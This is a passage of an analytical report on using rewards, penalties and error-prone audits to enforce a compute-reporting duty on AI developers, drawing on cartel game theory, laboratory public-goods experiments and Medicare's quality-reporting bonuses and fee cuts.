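
This works only if whichever tool is in use, rewards or penalties, is strong enough throughout the gap, which takes a larger budget. In a calculation for exactly twenty parties in random groups of five, a per-head budget of 0.5 is enough. Rewards then outweigh the violator's advantage when up to fourteen parties comply, and penalties do so when six or more comply. On average, there are about fifteen passes when fourteen parties comply and about ten when six do. The authority could also average several years of audits, but it would then be slower to notice a real collapse in compliance.

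### Penalties that fall on compliers

The false alarms discussed so far are a flaw that better audits could remove. But in a repeated game without an authority, the parties may have to punish one another in response to an alarm they know is false.

The classic case is a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep the price high, though each can secretly produce more. *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1982), a working paper published in 1984, studies when such a cartel can police itself. The members see only the market price, not one another's output, and a low price can mean either that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), a set of notes quoting the economist David Pearce, describes the "trigger" strategies used in these models. If the price falls below a set level, the firms compete for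 T periods and then resume cooperation. Porter found that it is often best to make T infinite, so that cooperation never resumes.

In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war punishes firms that kept the agreement, and all of them know it. They still have to carry out the price war, because if they ignored low prices on the grounds that nobody had cheated, a firm could cheat without setting one off.

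The cost of this is easy to work out. Let f be the chance of an alarm when everybody complied, m the chance of no alarm when one party violated, and L what each party loses when an alarm goes off. As with audit penalties, the smallest L that deters a violation is D/(1 − f − m). Compliers suffer it with probability f, so they lose on average:

fD/(1 − f − m)

With D = 0.6, f = 0.1 and m = 0.3, the loss is 0.1 per round, a tenth of the net gain of 1 that each member of a group of five gets from full compliance. Both kinds of error increase L, but only false alarms impose it on compliers. L stays the same if f is 0 and m is 0.4, or if f is 0.4 and m is 0, but the loss is zero in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

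In 1986, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti extended the analysis to punishments of any form. According to the same notes, the best arrangement uses only two levels of output. After each period, the firms either restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst, depending on the price. A milder punishment would have to follow a wider range of prices, including prices that are weaker evidence of cheating. If a stricter standard of evidence changes f from 0.1 to 0.02 and m from 0.3 to 0.5, L has to rise from 1 to 1.25, but the average loss to compliers falls from 0.1 to 0.025. Their 1990 paper, *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, extended this "bang-bang" property to a broad class of games, including games whose players differ.

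Chen and colleagues' policy also switches suddenly to penalties, but it does so after good news about compliance, whereas cartel members turn to punishment after bad news.

Waiting before passing judgement can also reduce the loss. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that when monitoring is imperfect, the delay before players receive information itself matters. Suppose the parties see the results of two rounds together and punish only if both set off an alarm. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.3, the average loss to compliers halves to 0.05 per round. But L must rise from 1 to 10, because a single violation now leads to punishment much less often. The parties also must not learn the first result early, because if the first round set off no alarm, they could violate safely in the second.

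A regulator has an advantage over a cartel because it can often tell which party an alarm concerns, and because its fines transfer money, whereas a price war destroys profits. But some alarms don't identify a developer. For example, national chip sales might exceed what all the reported training runs could have used. If the regulator then tightened the rules for all twenty developers, it might punish nineteen for one developer's violation, or all twenty for an error in the sales figures.

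### Abreu's order: penalty first

Dilip Abreu (1986) found a scheme that puts the penalty before the reward, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' order. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) quotes his description of a "two-phase punishment". When a cartel member cheats, all the firms earn very low profits for one period, then return to the most profitable agreement that this punishment can sustain. This punishment is harsher than a return to ordinary competition, and no punishment that treats all firms alike is more severe.

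A small example shows why a reward has to follow the penalty. Suppose that five developers each gain 1 a year from full reporting, a violator gains an extra 0.6, and all of them value next year's payoff at half of this year's. If a violation led to one year without any reporting, the violator would lose 1 next year, worth 0.5 now, so violating would still be worthwhile. If each developer also had to give up 0.3 during that year, the violator's total loss would be 1.3, worth 0.65 now, which would deter violations. The innocent developers accept this penalty because refusing would restart it and delay their reward, the return to full reporting, by another year. For each of them, that delay is equivalent to losing 0.65 now, which is more than the 0.3 they would save by refusing.

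Abreu (1988) generalised this idea to plans that include a punishment for departing from a punishment.

The two orders differ because they address different problems. Abreu's firms already comply and have no authority over them, and he asks how they can respond to a violation without the response itself breaking down. The authority in Chen and colleagues' model has to build compliance from almost nothing. An authority could combine the two orders by introducing a duty with rewards, moving to penalties, and then giving each penalised party a way back to better treatment.

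### A separate record for each party

Winston Harrington's 1988 model provides that way back. Harrington wanted to explain why firms often comply with environmental rules even though inspections are infrequent and fines are small. One reason fines are small, according to a passage Heyes quotes, is that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair."

In the model, the authority divides firms into two groups. It audits the light group rarely and fines it little or nothing, and it audits the strict group often and fines it more. A firm that fails an audit in the light group moves to the strict group, and a firm that passes one in the strict group can move back. Moving back is a reward that costs the authority nothing. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in the laboratory.

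Suppose that complying costs each of twenty developers 0.6 a year, and that they count next year's costs at 90% of this year's. The rules are:

- Light group: the authority audits 10% a year and moves those that fail to the strict group, without a fine.
- Strict group: the authority audits 50% a year and fines those that fail 0.8. Those that pass have a 30% chance of returning to the light group.

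The expected fine in the strict group is 0.4, which is too small to deter a violation by itself. But being in the light group is worth about 1.85 to a developer, and the chance of returning there is enough to make developers in the strict group comply. Those in the light group violate. On average, eight of the twenty developers are in the strict group and therefore comply. The authority carries out about 5.2 audits a year and never collects a fine. If it spread the same audits evenly, with the same fine of 0.8, the expected penalty would be about 0.21 and nobody would comply.

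The authority doesn't need to estimate the compliance rate, so it can't leave the whole population noncompliant by switching too early. Audit errors still raise the minimum fine in the strict group, from 0.7 without errors to about 1.26 with f = 0.05 and m = 0.3. Even then, only about a third of developers comply, because the authority catches fewer violators in the light group and moves fewer of them to the strict one.

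Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a version that needs fewer audits. The authority moves firms into the strict group at random, and they leave only after passing an inspection. In the example, everyone in the light group violates, so moving 10% of them at random each year has the same effect as auditing 10% and saves 1.2 audits a year. Because the move is random, missed violations in the light group also no longer matter.

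The weakness of both versions is that the light group keeps violating. That may be tolerable for routine pollution, where forty per cent compliance is better than none, but it is much less tolerable for a register meant to reveal dangerous training runs, because twelve of the twenty developers would be missing from it at any time.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, also questioned the model itself, arguing that its results depend heavily on all firms being identical and on the authority knowing their compliance costs, and may not hold otherwise. In the example, a developer whose cost was 0.8 instead of 0.6 would violate in both groups. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* proposes that a firm's group should also depend on whether it has adopted cleaner technology, which would strengthen deterrence by changing the mix of firms. For compute reporting, the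 equivalent might be lighter treatment for developers that install equipment to log their own computing use.

### Which errors make punishment worthwhile

Two recent models of indirect reciprocity address when punishment is worthwhile if information is poor. In indirect reciprocity, people help those with a good reputation and expect strangers to do the same for them. A donor gives up c to provide a recipient with a benefit b, and observers then label the donor good or bad.

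In Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, donors can either refuse to help a bad recipient or punish it, paying α to make it lose β. Two kinds of error occur. Observers may mistake a refusal for help, which is a missed violation, and they notice refusals only with probability ξ. They may also attach the wrong label with probability μ, in either direction, which weakens reputation by a factor of q = 1 − 2μ. Murase looked for rules of behaviour that no individual could profitably abandon:

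Refusing to help the bad is enough if qξb > c

Punishing the bad requires qξ(b + β) > c and q(b + β) > α

With punishment, a bad reputation does more harm to the person who has it, so punishment can sustain cooperation when errors are too common for refusal alone to do so. But it also lowers the average payoff. When people only refuse, the average payoff is (1 − μ)(b − c), and punishing reduces it by μ(α + β). Neither payoff includes missed violations.

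With b = 1.5, c = 1, α = 1.2, β = 3 and qξ = 0.5, refusal alone fails to sustain cooperation. If most of the error comes from missed violations (q = 0.9 and ξ = 0.56), punishment sustains cooperation and the average payoff is about 0.27. If most of it comes from wrong labels (q = 0.56 and ξ = 0.9), punishment also sustains cooperation, but people punish so many innocent parties that the average payoff is about −0.54, which is lower than if nobody ever helped anybody.

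This is the same asymmetry as in the cartel, where only false alarms impose a loss on those who comply. Murase suggests that a society should label uncertain cases good and compensate by punishing proven bad ones strongly. An authority that followed this advice would need a high legal limit on penalties.

Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, studied missing rather than wrong information. If observers see only some actions and leave a party's label unchanged after the others, cooperation is no harder to sustain, because halving the share of actions they see also doubles how long each label lasts, and the two effects cancel. Cooperation becomes harder if labels are sometimes unavailable, because people have to give unknown parties the benefit of the doubt. When a label is available with probability s, refusal alone sustains cooperation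 only if sb > c, so in the example labels must be available at least two thirds of the time. Punishment lowers that threshold to about 27% without reducing the average payoff, because wrong labels are negligible in this model.

An authority with few auditors should keep each verdict in force until the next audit rather than letting it expire at the end of the year. For a developer audited every four years, the result would then stand for four years. The exact cancellation assumes patient parties, though, and a developer that expects to win or lose the race within two years has much less to fear from a bad record in the third.

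## Laboratory experiments

Experimenters test how people respond to rewards, penalties and wrong verdicts by having volunteers, nearly always students, play simple games for cash. Most use the public goods game. In each round, each player typically has 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared pool, and players exchange their earnings for cash at the end. Without incentives, players tend to contribute about half of their tokens at first and less as the game goes on. Many are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do and cut back when they see others keeping their tokens.

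### Rewards and penalties together

At Beijing Normal University, 792 students played in fixed groups of four for 50 rounds. Each token in the pool grew to 1.6 tokens before the group shared it, so a player earned 0.6 tokens more by keeping a token than by contributing it. Some groups played without incentives. In the others, an institution used players' contributions to choose one player each round to reward or penalise. Some groups faced only rewards, some only penalties, and some both. The usual reward or penalty was 20 tokens, though in two variants it rose or fell with the group's total contribution.

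Groups that faced both rewards and penalties contributed significantly more than groups that faced only one, and their contributions rose between the first round and the last. With penalties alone, contributions were higher than with no incentives but fell slightly over time. With rewards alone, contributions fell during the game and were not significantly higher than with no incentives. The advantage of combining rewards and penalties agrees with Chen and colleagues' model.

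Players' decision-making fits the model less well. A later analysis of the same games treated each contribution as a weighted sum of the player's own last contribution, the other members' average contribution, and any reward or penalty the player had just received. On average, receiving a reward or penalty changed the next contribution by less than one token. The weight on the other members' average was similar under every type of incentive, at 0.52 to 0.55. The main difference was that players put more weight on their own last contribution when penalties were possible.

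If the weights on a player's own contribution and on the others' average add up to 1, the group's contributions hold steady. If they add up to 0.98, contributions fall by about 63% over 50 rounds. The sum was close to 1 in most groups that faced both incentives, and below 1 in most groups that faced only rewards or no incentives.

Incentives therefore seem to have worked mainly because players knew about them, even if they had not just received one. This would help a regulator that can audit only a few developers a year. However, penalties went mostly to low contributors, who tended to move towards the group average anyway, so the effect of the penalty is hard to isolate. An average near zero could also result from players reacting in opposite ways. The analysis found no significant evidence for the evolutionary models' assumption that players copy the highest earners in their group.

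No published experiment appears to have tested an institution that rewards contributors when compliance is below a set rate and penalises non-contributors when it is above that rate. In Beijing, two variants linked the size of the incentive to the group's contributions, but no variant linked the choice between rewards and penalties to them. A direct test would compare the switching institution with one that used the opposite order and one that always split the same budget between rewards and penalties.

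When experimenters let one player reward and punish the others, that leader tends to turn to penalties when contributions fall. Chen and colleagues' policy does the opposite. One likely reason is that leaders react to individuals rather than to a compliance rate, so more violators means more people who seem to deserve a penalty. A leader who has been offering rewards may also take falling contributions as a sign that the rewards have failed. In the model, the main reason to delay penalties is that a fixed budget is too weak when spread over many violators. This matters little in a small group, where the leader can often penalise every violator. The model also leaves out the risk that conditional cooperators may stop contributing if they see violators go unpunished. Officials could face similar pressure to penalise early.

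### After the incentives end

Nakagawa, Lefebvre and Stenger (2022), in *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference*, studied the effects of a temporary incentive. At the University of Strasbourg, 120 students played in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. The first five rounds had no incentive, the next ten had one, and the last fifteen again had none. In the penalty condition, players could pay a quarter of a token to take one token from another player. In the reward condition, they could give each other approval points, which had no cash value. In the third condition, an on-screen message recommended that everyone contribute all 20 tokens.

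| Incentive | Group contribution before (out of 80) | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | 21.5 | 59.0 | 30.5 |
| Approval points | 21.5 | 43.1 | 27.2 |
| Message | 19.9 | 35.1 | 20.5 |

Penalties raised contributions most, but about three quarters of the gain disappeared when they ended. Approval points lost a similar share of their gain, and the message lost nearly all of its gain. Nakagawa and colleagues still conclude that the message had a lasting effect, because contributions in the final phase were higher than the downward trend over the rounds would suggest. That conclusion is uncertain because each condition had only ten groups, and no group played all 30 rounds without an incentive, so the experiment cannot show directly how far contributions would have fallen without one.

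Results from experiments with approval points also poorly predict what happens when an authority stops paying money. Nakagawa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which cooperation fell below that of the control groups after temporary monetary incentives ended. Cooperation could fall in the same way under a reward-then-penalty scheme if the payments stopped before developers believed the penalties were real.

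### False alarms and missed violations

In theory, false alarms and missed violations equally weaken the incentive to comply. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) point out that testing this with court records is nearly impossible, because nobody can reliably separate correct convictions from wrongful ones. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set both error rates.

*Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) tested fines on 390 first-year economics students in Copenhagen, who played in groups of five. Keeping a token was worth 0.7 more to a player than contributing it. A computer fined players either 60% or 80% of what they kept, so only the higher fine made contributing the better choice. Without fines, players contributed 24% of their tokens on average. An accurate 80% fine raised this to 86%. An accurate 60% fine roughly doubled contributions, even though keeping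 the tokens still paid more.

The computer then made mistakes at a rate of 25% or 50%. In one condition, the mistakes were false alarms, and players paid the fine for keeping everything, however much they had contributed. In the other, the computer missed violations, and players who had kept money paid no fine. Contributions fell by between 23% and 42%. Players who cared only about money would have stopped contributing, because even the lower error rate reduces the effect of an 80% fine to 60% (0.8 × 0.75), which is less than the 70% needed.

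False alarms and missed violations did about the same harm in three of the four combinations of fine and error rate. In the fourth, with an 80% fine and a 50% error rate, players contributed 1.7 tokens less under false alarms than under missed violations. In nearly every case, players earned less with error-prone fines than in the first round, before there were any fines. This comparison overstates earnings without fines, because contributions had not yet declined in the first round.

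Markussen and colleagues also measured how much the student players would pay to face missed violations instead of false alarms. False alarms cost players more because they waste money on fining those who contributed. Avoiding them was worth 3 to 8 tokens a round, depending on the fine and the error rate, and players were willing to pay 3.8 to 5.5 tokens on average. In a survey about what other participants would think, 58% rated a false alarm as unfair or very unfair, compared with 45% for a missed violation. Yet players showed no sign of paying extra for fairness, beyond the money they would save by avoiding false alarms.

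Rizzolli and Stanca found that false alarms, which convicted innocent players, weakened deterrence more than missed thefts did. In their experiments at the University of Milan–Bicocca, a player could steal €10 from another. A convicted player was fined €10 but kept any stolen money. In the first experiment, 48 students each faced every condition. When verdicts were always accurate, 29% stole, compared with between 77% and 87% when verdicts could be wrong.

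The second experiment gave each of 144 students a single decision. In two conditions, players started with €10. In the other two, Rizzolli and Stanca changed the starting amount to find out why false alarms did more harm:

| Type of error (50% rate) | Starting money | Honest player ends with | Thief ends with | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | €10 | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75% |
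| False alarms | €10 | €0 or €10 | €10 | 92% |
| Missed violations | €0 | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94% |
| False alarms | €20 | €10 or €20 | €20 | 78% |

Stealing gains a player €5 on average in every row. More students stole when the possible outcomes were €0 and €10 than when they were €10 and €20, whichever type of error the experiment used. Risk aversion predicts this, because a risk-averse person values the first €10 more than the second. False alarms did more harm in the original comparison because they could leave an honest player with nothing, and the injustice of a false alarm seems to have made no difference.

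In Dickson, Gordon and Huber's *Enforcement and Compliance in an Uncertain World* (2009), one participant, the monitor, decided whether to punish the others based on error-prone information about their contributions. According to Markussen and colleagues, false alarms and missed violations did similar harm at first, but contributions later fell faster under false alarms. This difference arose because monitors punished less often when they knew that an apparent violator might be innocent. Contributors reacted about equally to either kind of mistake. In another condition, monitors could pay for error-free information. False alarms reduced contributions more when the monitor had chosen to risk them than when the experimenters had imposed them, although monitors who chose that risk also punished more often.

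Large differences in harm appeared only when false alarms exposed honest players to a serious loss or made the person in charge reluctant to punish, so these results conflict less than they seem to. In Copenhagen, the computer fined players automatically, so reluctance could not affect the fines. The one exception to the Copenhagen result, with the higher fine and the higher error rate, was also the case in which false alarms cost contributors most. If officials at an AI authority could choose whether to impose a fine, knowing that false alarms occur might lead them to let some real violators go. The authority would then make both kinds of error, even if its audits never missed a violation.

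### Weak penalties can be worse than none

Ambrus and Greiner, in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied false alarms in a game where players could punish one another. At the University of New South Wales, 339 students played in fixed groups of three for 50 rounds, contributing either all 20 tokens or none in each round. In half of the conditions, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing as a refusal to contribute, while refusals were always shown correctly. Each token a player spent on regular punishment took three from the target, up to what the target had earned that round. Each token spent on strong punishment took six, without that limit.

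| Punishment available | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, false alarms | Net earnings, accurate records | Net earnings, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

Players would earn 30 tokens a round if everybody contributed and nobody punished, and 20 if nobody contributed or punished. With regular punishment and false alarms, they earned less than 20, although they contributed nearly half of the time. Players spent more than twice as many tokens on regular punishment when records could be wrong. After being punished, contributors were less likely to contribute in the next round, while non-contributors were more likely to. Strong punishment raised contributions just enough to make up for its cost, so players earned about as much as they did without punishment.

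A regression supports the claim that regular punishment is worse than none, but a simpler comparison of group averages does not find a significant difference. Under false alarms, strong punishment led to significantly higher earnings than regular punishment. An authority with error-prone audits and a low legal limit on fines might therefore pay for enforcement, and anger some compliers, without gaining much compliance. However, fines would waste less than the punishment in this experiment did.

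### Choosing who enforces the rule

The parties' preferences matter if a reporting duty needs their support. In *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017) let groups vote between peer punishment and punishment by a central authority. The 475 students at Zhejiang University of Technology in Hangzhou played in groups of five with a multiplier of 2, which makes the violator's advantage 0.6 per token. The central authority was a computer that fined apparent violators 16 of their 20 tokens and charged each player 3 tokens a round. Under peer punishment, each token a player spent took four from the target. Groups tried both systems before voting four times.

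In some conditions, one or both systems misreported 10% of contributions, in either direction. Under central fines, this reduces the incentive from 0.8 to 0.64 per token, which is still enough to make contributing worthwhile. The main version of the experiment allowed only full contributions or none, and its groups voted as follows:

| Where errors occurred | Share of votes won by central fines |
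|---|---|
| Nowhere | About 50% |
| Peer punishment only | More than 90% |
| Central fines only | About 30% |
| Both systems | About 70% |

Groups strongly preferred the system with better information. When both systems were equally unreliable, groups leaned towards the central authority, although the increase from 50% to 70% was statistically significant in only one of the four votes. A second version, in which players could contribute any whole number of tokens, showed a similar shift, significant in two votes.

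Errors reduced earnings by about 20% under peer punishment and 12% under central fines. They also lowered the average punishment players gave violators from 3.0 points to 2.1, and raised it for contributors from 0.2 to 0.4. When information was accurate, violators therefore lost 11.2 more tokens to punishment than contributors did, close to the 12 tokens gained by violating. With errors, the difference was only 6.8 tokens.

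Differences in earnings explained only about half of the effect of errors on the votes. Markussen and colleagues suggest that people dislike punishing someone who may be innocent, and that a wrongful penalty feels more like a betrayal when it comes from another member of the group. If developers feel the same way, they may prefer an independent authority to a system where rivals accuse one another. The preference might be weaker for a real authority, whose officials have opinions and discretion, than for a computer that follows fixed rules.

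Pan, Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for rewards in *Costly Rewards Sustain Cooperation with Imperfect Monitoring*. When contributions were not fully visible, rewards from a central authority generally produced the most cooperation, while rewards from other players produced the greatest economic efficiency. Participants strongly preferred central rewards. These results suggest that central rewards can work despite imperfect information, which is encouraging for the first phase of a reward-then-penalty scheme. However, the Beijing groups with central rewards alone contributed no more than groups without incentives. One possible reason is that the Beijing institution rewarded only one player per round, so a player could contribute a great deal and still receive nothing. Pan and colleagues did not compare rewards with penalties, so their experiment does not show when to switch from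 one to the other.

### Compliance under audits

Harrington's model, in which firms move between lightly and strictly inspected groups according to their record, predicts that a firm will change its behaviour completely when the balance of costs changes. Cason and Gangadharan tested this with 114 students at Purdue University. Players faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars in the lightly inspected group, and a 50% chance and a fine of 300 in the strictly inspected group. The researchers varied the cost of complying and the chance that a strictly inspected player who passed would return to the light group.

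| Cost of complying | Violations with a 10% chance of return: predicted | Observed | Violations with a 90% chance of return: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 22% | 0% | 18% |
| 200 | 100% | 49% | 0% | 37% |
| 375 | 100% | 81% | 100% | 64% |

These figures are for the strictly inspected group. The middle row is the most important test. Complying there costs 200 and the expected fine is only 150, so in theory everyone violates unless they have a good chance of returning to the light group, in which case everyone complies. In the experiment, a good chance of returning reduced violations only from 49% to 37%. In the light group, where the theory predicts that everyone violates at these three costs, 73% to 93% of decisions were violations.

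Cason and Gangadharan explain this with a model in which people are more likely to choose an option the more it pays, but sometimes choose a worse one. They found no sign that risk aversion accounted for the pattern. Their formula has the same S-shape as the imitation rule in Nguyen and colleagues' model. With a curve of this kind, many developers may still violate if the authority sets its audit rate only just high enough to make compliance more profitable. In the earlier example, a 26% audit rate and a penalty of 2.4 gave compliance a slight advantage, but only about 56% of developers would comply even with a strong response to payoffs (β = 10). Reaching 90% would take an audit rate of about 34%.

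The results do not seem to depend on the words "comply" and "violate". Cason and Gangadharan compare one of their conditions with an experiment by Clark and colleagues (2004), which called the two choices "Option A" and "Option B". Compliance in the strict group was 63% in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment and 75% in Clark and colleagues'. In the light group, it was 11% and 12%, respectively.

A tax experiment by Alm and colleagues (1993), which Cason and Gangadharan also describe, compared checking earlier periods with checking later ones after a failed audit. Participants complied less when the checks covered later periods, because they could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly for the next two periods. An AI authority could check earlier periods only if developers or data centres kept records of past computing use.

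Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found that a larger penalty deterred violations more than an equivalent increase in the chance of punishment, although studies of real crime find the opposite. In a review of earlier experiments, Markussen and colleagues describe a similar result from DeAngelo and Charness's experiment on speeding, which compared severe, unlikely fines with mild, likely ones that had the same expected cost. They also describe an experiment by Dai, Hogarth and Villeval in which audits stopped without warning. Cooperation lasted much longer if the audits had been infrequent and irregular, because players took longer to realise that the audits had ended. Irregular audits could help an authority that has to suspend inspections temporarily, for example because of a budget cut.

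### From students to firms

The stakes in these experiments were small. Participants earned an average of about €12 in Milan, the equivalent of US$9 in Hangzhou, and AU$29 in Sydney. A fine couldn't ruin them, as it might ruin a small developer, and a wrong verdict didn't damage anybody's career.

Players also made their decisions alone, which Cason and Gangadharan acknowledge as a limitation. A large developer with a legal department may come closer to the sharp response the theory predicts. But its managers may disagree, or the people who know about a training run may not be the ones who file the report.

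Most of the experiments also told players the rules and the error rates in advance, but developers would have to guess a new authority's error rates, and could appeal against its decisions or lobby to change them. None of the experiments let players leave, so none could test Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov's prediction that false alarms drive compliers away.

Students in different countries did behave similarly in one respect. Markussen, Putterman and Wang chose the fees and fines in Hangzhou based on votes in an earlier Danish experiment. They expected an even split in the vote when information was accurate, and got one. They note, however, that some anthropologists consider students a poor guide to the rest of society. The monitors' reluctance to punish may be a better guide to a real authority than the contributors' behaviour is to firms, because officials who decide on fines are individuals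 too.

Data from real firms give some support to the findings on past records. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills, which found that regulators inspected a mill more often for one or two quarters after discovering a violation. Another study, of Canadian petroleum storage sites, found that inspections reduced later violations, but only slightly.

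## Public programmes that paid first and penalised later

In 2007 Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began paying doctors and other health professionals a bonus for reporting data on the quality of their care, such as whether they had screened patients for high blood pressure. It later cut the fees of those who reported nothing. The money depended on whether they reported the data, not on how good the results were, so the scheme resembles a compute reporting duty more closely than most public programmes do.

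### Ten years of the Physician Quality Reporting System

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, published yearly figures in *2014 Reporting Experience Including Trends (2007-2014)* (2016) and *2016 Physician Quality Reporting System Reporting Experience and Trends*. Bonuses and cuts are percentages of a professional's Medicare fees. Participants are professionals who submitted any data, though they needed to submit a fuller set to earn a bonus.

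| Reporting year | Bonus | Later fee cut for not reporting | Share that participated | Share that earned a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1.5% | None | 15% | 8% |
| 2008 | 1.5% | None | 16% | 9% |
| 2009 | 2.0% | None | 21% | 12% |
| 2010 | 2.0% | None | 26% | 19% |
| 2011 | 1.0% | None | 29% | 24% |
| 2012 | 0.5% | None | 36% | 31% |
| 2013 | 0.5% | 1.5% in 2015 | 51% | 39% |
| 2014 | 0.5% | 2.0% in 2016 | 62% | 44% |
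| 2015 | None | 2.0% in 2017 | 69% | – |
| 2016 | None | 2.0% in 2018 | 72% | – |

Congress fixed the date of the switch from bonuses to penalties in advance. The Affordable Care Act, passed in March 2010, required fee cuts from 2015, and CMS based the first cuts on reports for 2013. When Congress chose the date, participation in the latest full year was 21%. It passed 50% in 2013, and the authority described by Chen and colleagues would switch at 50% if rewards and penalties had equal leverage, but this match was a coincidence. If compliance means earning the bonus, it was 31% in the last year before penalties applied and never reached 50% while bonuses lasted.

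CMS doesn't seem to have expected penalties. In May 2009 William Kassler, one of its chief medical officers, said that CMS had "no intention of making PQRI mandatory" (I.M. Matters, *PQRI overhaul finds faults and inputs fixes for 2009*, 2009). PQRI, the Physician Quality Reporting Initiative, was the scheme's original name. Reporting remained formally voluntary, but ten months later Congress enacted fee cuts for those who didn't report. CMS (2015) says the statute required the cuts.

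One advantage of a fixed date over a switch point is that no doctor could prolong the bonuses by holding back a report, as the eleventh of the twenty developers could.

CMS paid $1.63 billion in bonuses over eight years, or about $750 per bonus. Yearly spending rose from $36 million for 2007, when the reporting period was only six months, to $224 million for 2014. At the 2010 rate of 2%, the 2014 bonuses would have cost about $900 million. Rewards become more expensive as they succeed, as Oliver described, and Congress limited the expense by lowering the rate long before the bonuses ended.

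### Why participation rose

Participation grew fastest in 2013, the first year in which not reporting led to a fee cut. It also grew between 2010 and 2012, while the bonus fell from 2% to 0.5%, so the size of each year's bonus can't explain the trend. Some professionals may have started reporting early to be ready for the penalties.

But at the same time, CMS was changing how professionals could report. In 2010 it began to let large practices report for all their professionals together, and by 2013 practices of any size could do so. From 2012, professionals could also take part through accountable care organisations, networks of providers that share responsibility for a group of patients. These two routes account for about three quarters of the growth in participants between 2012 and 2014. In 2014, 538 large practices reported on behalf of 202,408 professionals, an average of 376 each. One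 practice's decision could therefore add hundreds of compliers to the count, whereas in the evolutionary models compliance spreads gradually as individuals copy each other.

Reporting also became easier for individuals. From 2008 they could report through registries, databases that many already used to send data to researchers. According to CMS (2009), nearly 96% of those who tried a registry that year earned the bonus, compared with a little over half of all participants. The number of quality measures grew from 74 in 2007 to 284 in 2014, so more specialists could find some that fitted their work. A separate payment adjustment, which used the same data to judge the quality of care, also took effect in 2015. Any of these changes could have raised participation even without the penalty.

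There is no good comparison group, because nearly every eligible professional in the country faced the same bonuses and cuts in the same years. Professionals who billed through certain small rural hospitals faced the cuts one year later than everyone else. A researcher could compare the two groups, but rural hospitals differ from city practices in many ways, and their staff knew the cuts were coming.

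Participation continued to rise after the last bonus year, from 62% to 72%. By contrast, contributions in Nakagawa and colleagues' experiment fell once the incentives ended. Medicare's fee cuts were already in force when the bonuses stopped, so these figures don't show what happens when payments end and nothing replaces them.

### Reports that Medicare wrongly rejected

The first year went badly. Congress passed the law in December 2006 and required CMS to start collecting data in July 2007, which left no time to build a new system. Professionals therefore had to add quality codes to their ordinary bills. CMS's *Physician Quality Reporting Initiative (PQRI) 2007 Reporting Experience* (2008) found that 48% of the 14 million codes were invalid. Only 52% of participants earned a bonus.

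Most of the invalid codes came from professionals who hadn't followed the specifications. About 19% of all codes arrived with the wrong procedure code and 14% with the wrong diagnosis, while 6% concerned patients outside the measure's age range. Another 12% lacked the professional's individual identification number, which Medicare didn't yet require on ordinary bills. Billing software caused some of those omissions.

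Other failures came from software that sometimes split a bill in two on its way to Medicare, separating the quality code from the treatment it described. Kassler said that systems had stripped the codes from 6% of claims, and that in some cases "the doctor did everything right". In its own analysis, CMS found that 6% of quality codes had arrived without any procedure code, but it could match only about a third of those bills to their missing halves, so it estimated that splitting had affected about 2% of codes.

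CMS then corrected its method and reran the 2007 data. In November 2009 it announced that more than 3,900 additional professionals had earned a bonus, worth over $860 each on average. CMS had originally paid about 56,700 professionals, so its false-alarm rate, the share of qualifying professionals it wrongly refused, was at least 6%. The true rate may be higher, because this figure counts only the mistakes that CMS could find and was willing to correct.

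Participants had little chance to correct their mistakes. CMS didn't let them resubmit codes, because it feared that a large number of corrected bills would delay payments to all doctors. The message confirming receipt of a code didn't show whether the code was valid. In American Medical News (2008), the head of the Medical Group Management Association (MGMA), which represents medical practices, complained that CMS waited 18 months after the start of a reporting year to tell doctors whether they were reporting correctly. A doctor who misread the rules in July 2007 could therefore repeat the mistake for the rest of that year and into the next.

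The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed doctors about the first year, and about a quarter of the more than 400 who responded planned to drop out, American Medical News reported. According to AMA figures in ENTtoday (2009), 40% of participants had received a bonus, 29% had not, and 31% still didn't know almost a year after the reporting period ended. The same article describes a practice that spent $5,796 worth of nurses' time on the forms and decided to stop. The average bonus per practice for 2007 was $4,713.

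Doctors with a complaint were probably more likely to answer the survey, and doctors did not leave the programme in large numbers as predicted. The number of participants rose by almost half in 2008, although the number of eligible professionals rose nearly as fast. But these mistakes cost doctors only a bonus. If the same system had carried a penalty from the start, CMS would have been fining people for the faults of their billing software. This experience supports the earlier argument for paying first while an authority is still correcting its rules.

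MGMA also called for an appeals process, according to Ophthalmology Management's *PQRI Report Card*. By the time the fee cuts arrived, professionals could ask CMS for an informal review. About 12,900 avoided the 2015 cut this way, and about 28,100 had avoided the 2016 cut before CMS finished its reviews. If all 28,100 had reported properly, CMS initially misjudged about 4% of those who complied. The real rate could be higher, because some people with a good case never asked for a review, or lower, because CMS may have been lenient in some reviews.

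### Who took the penalty

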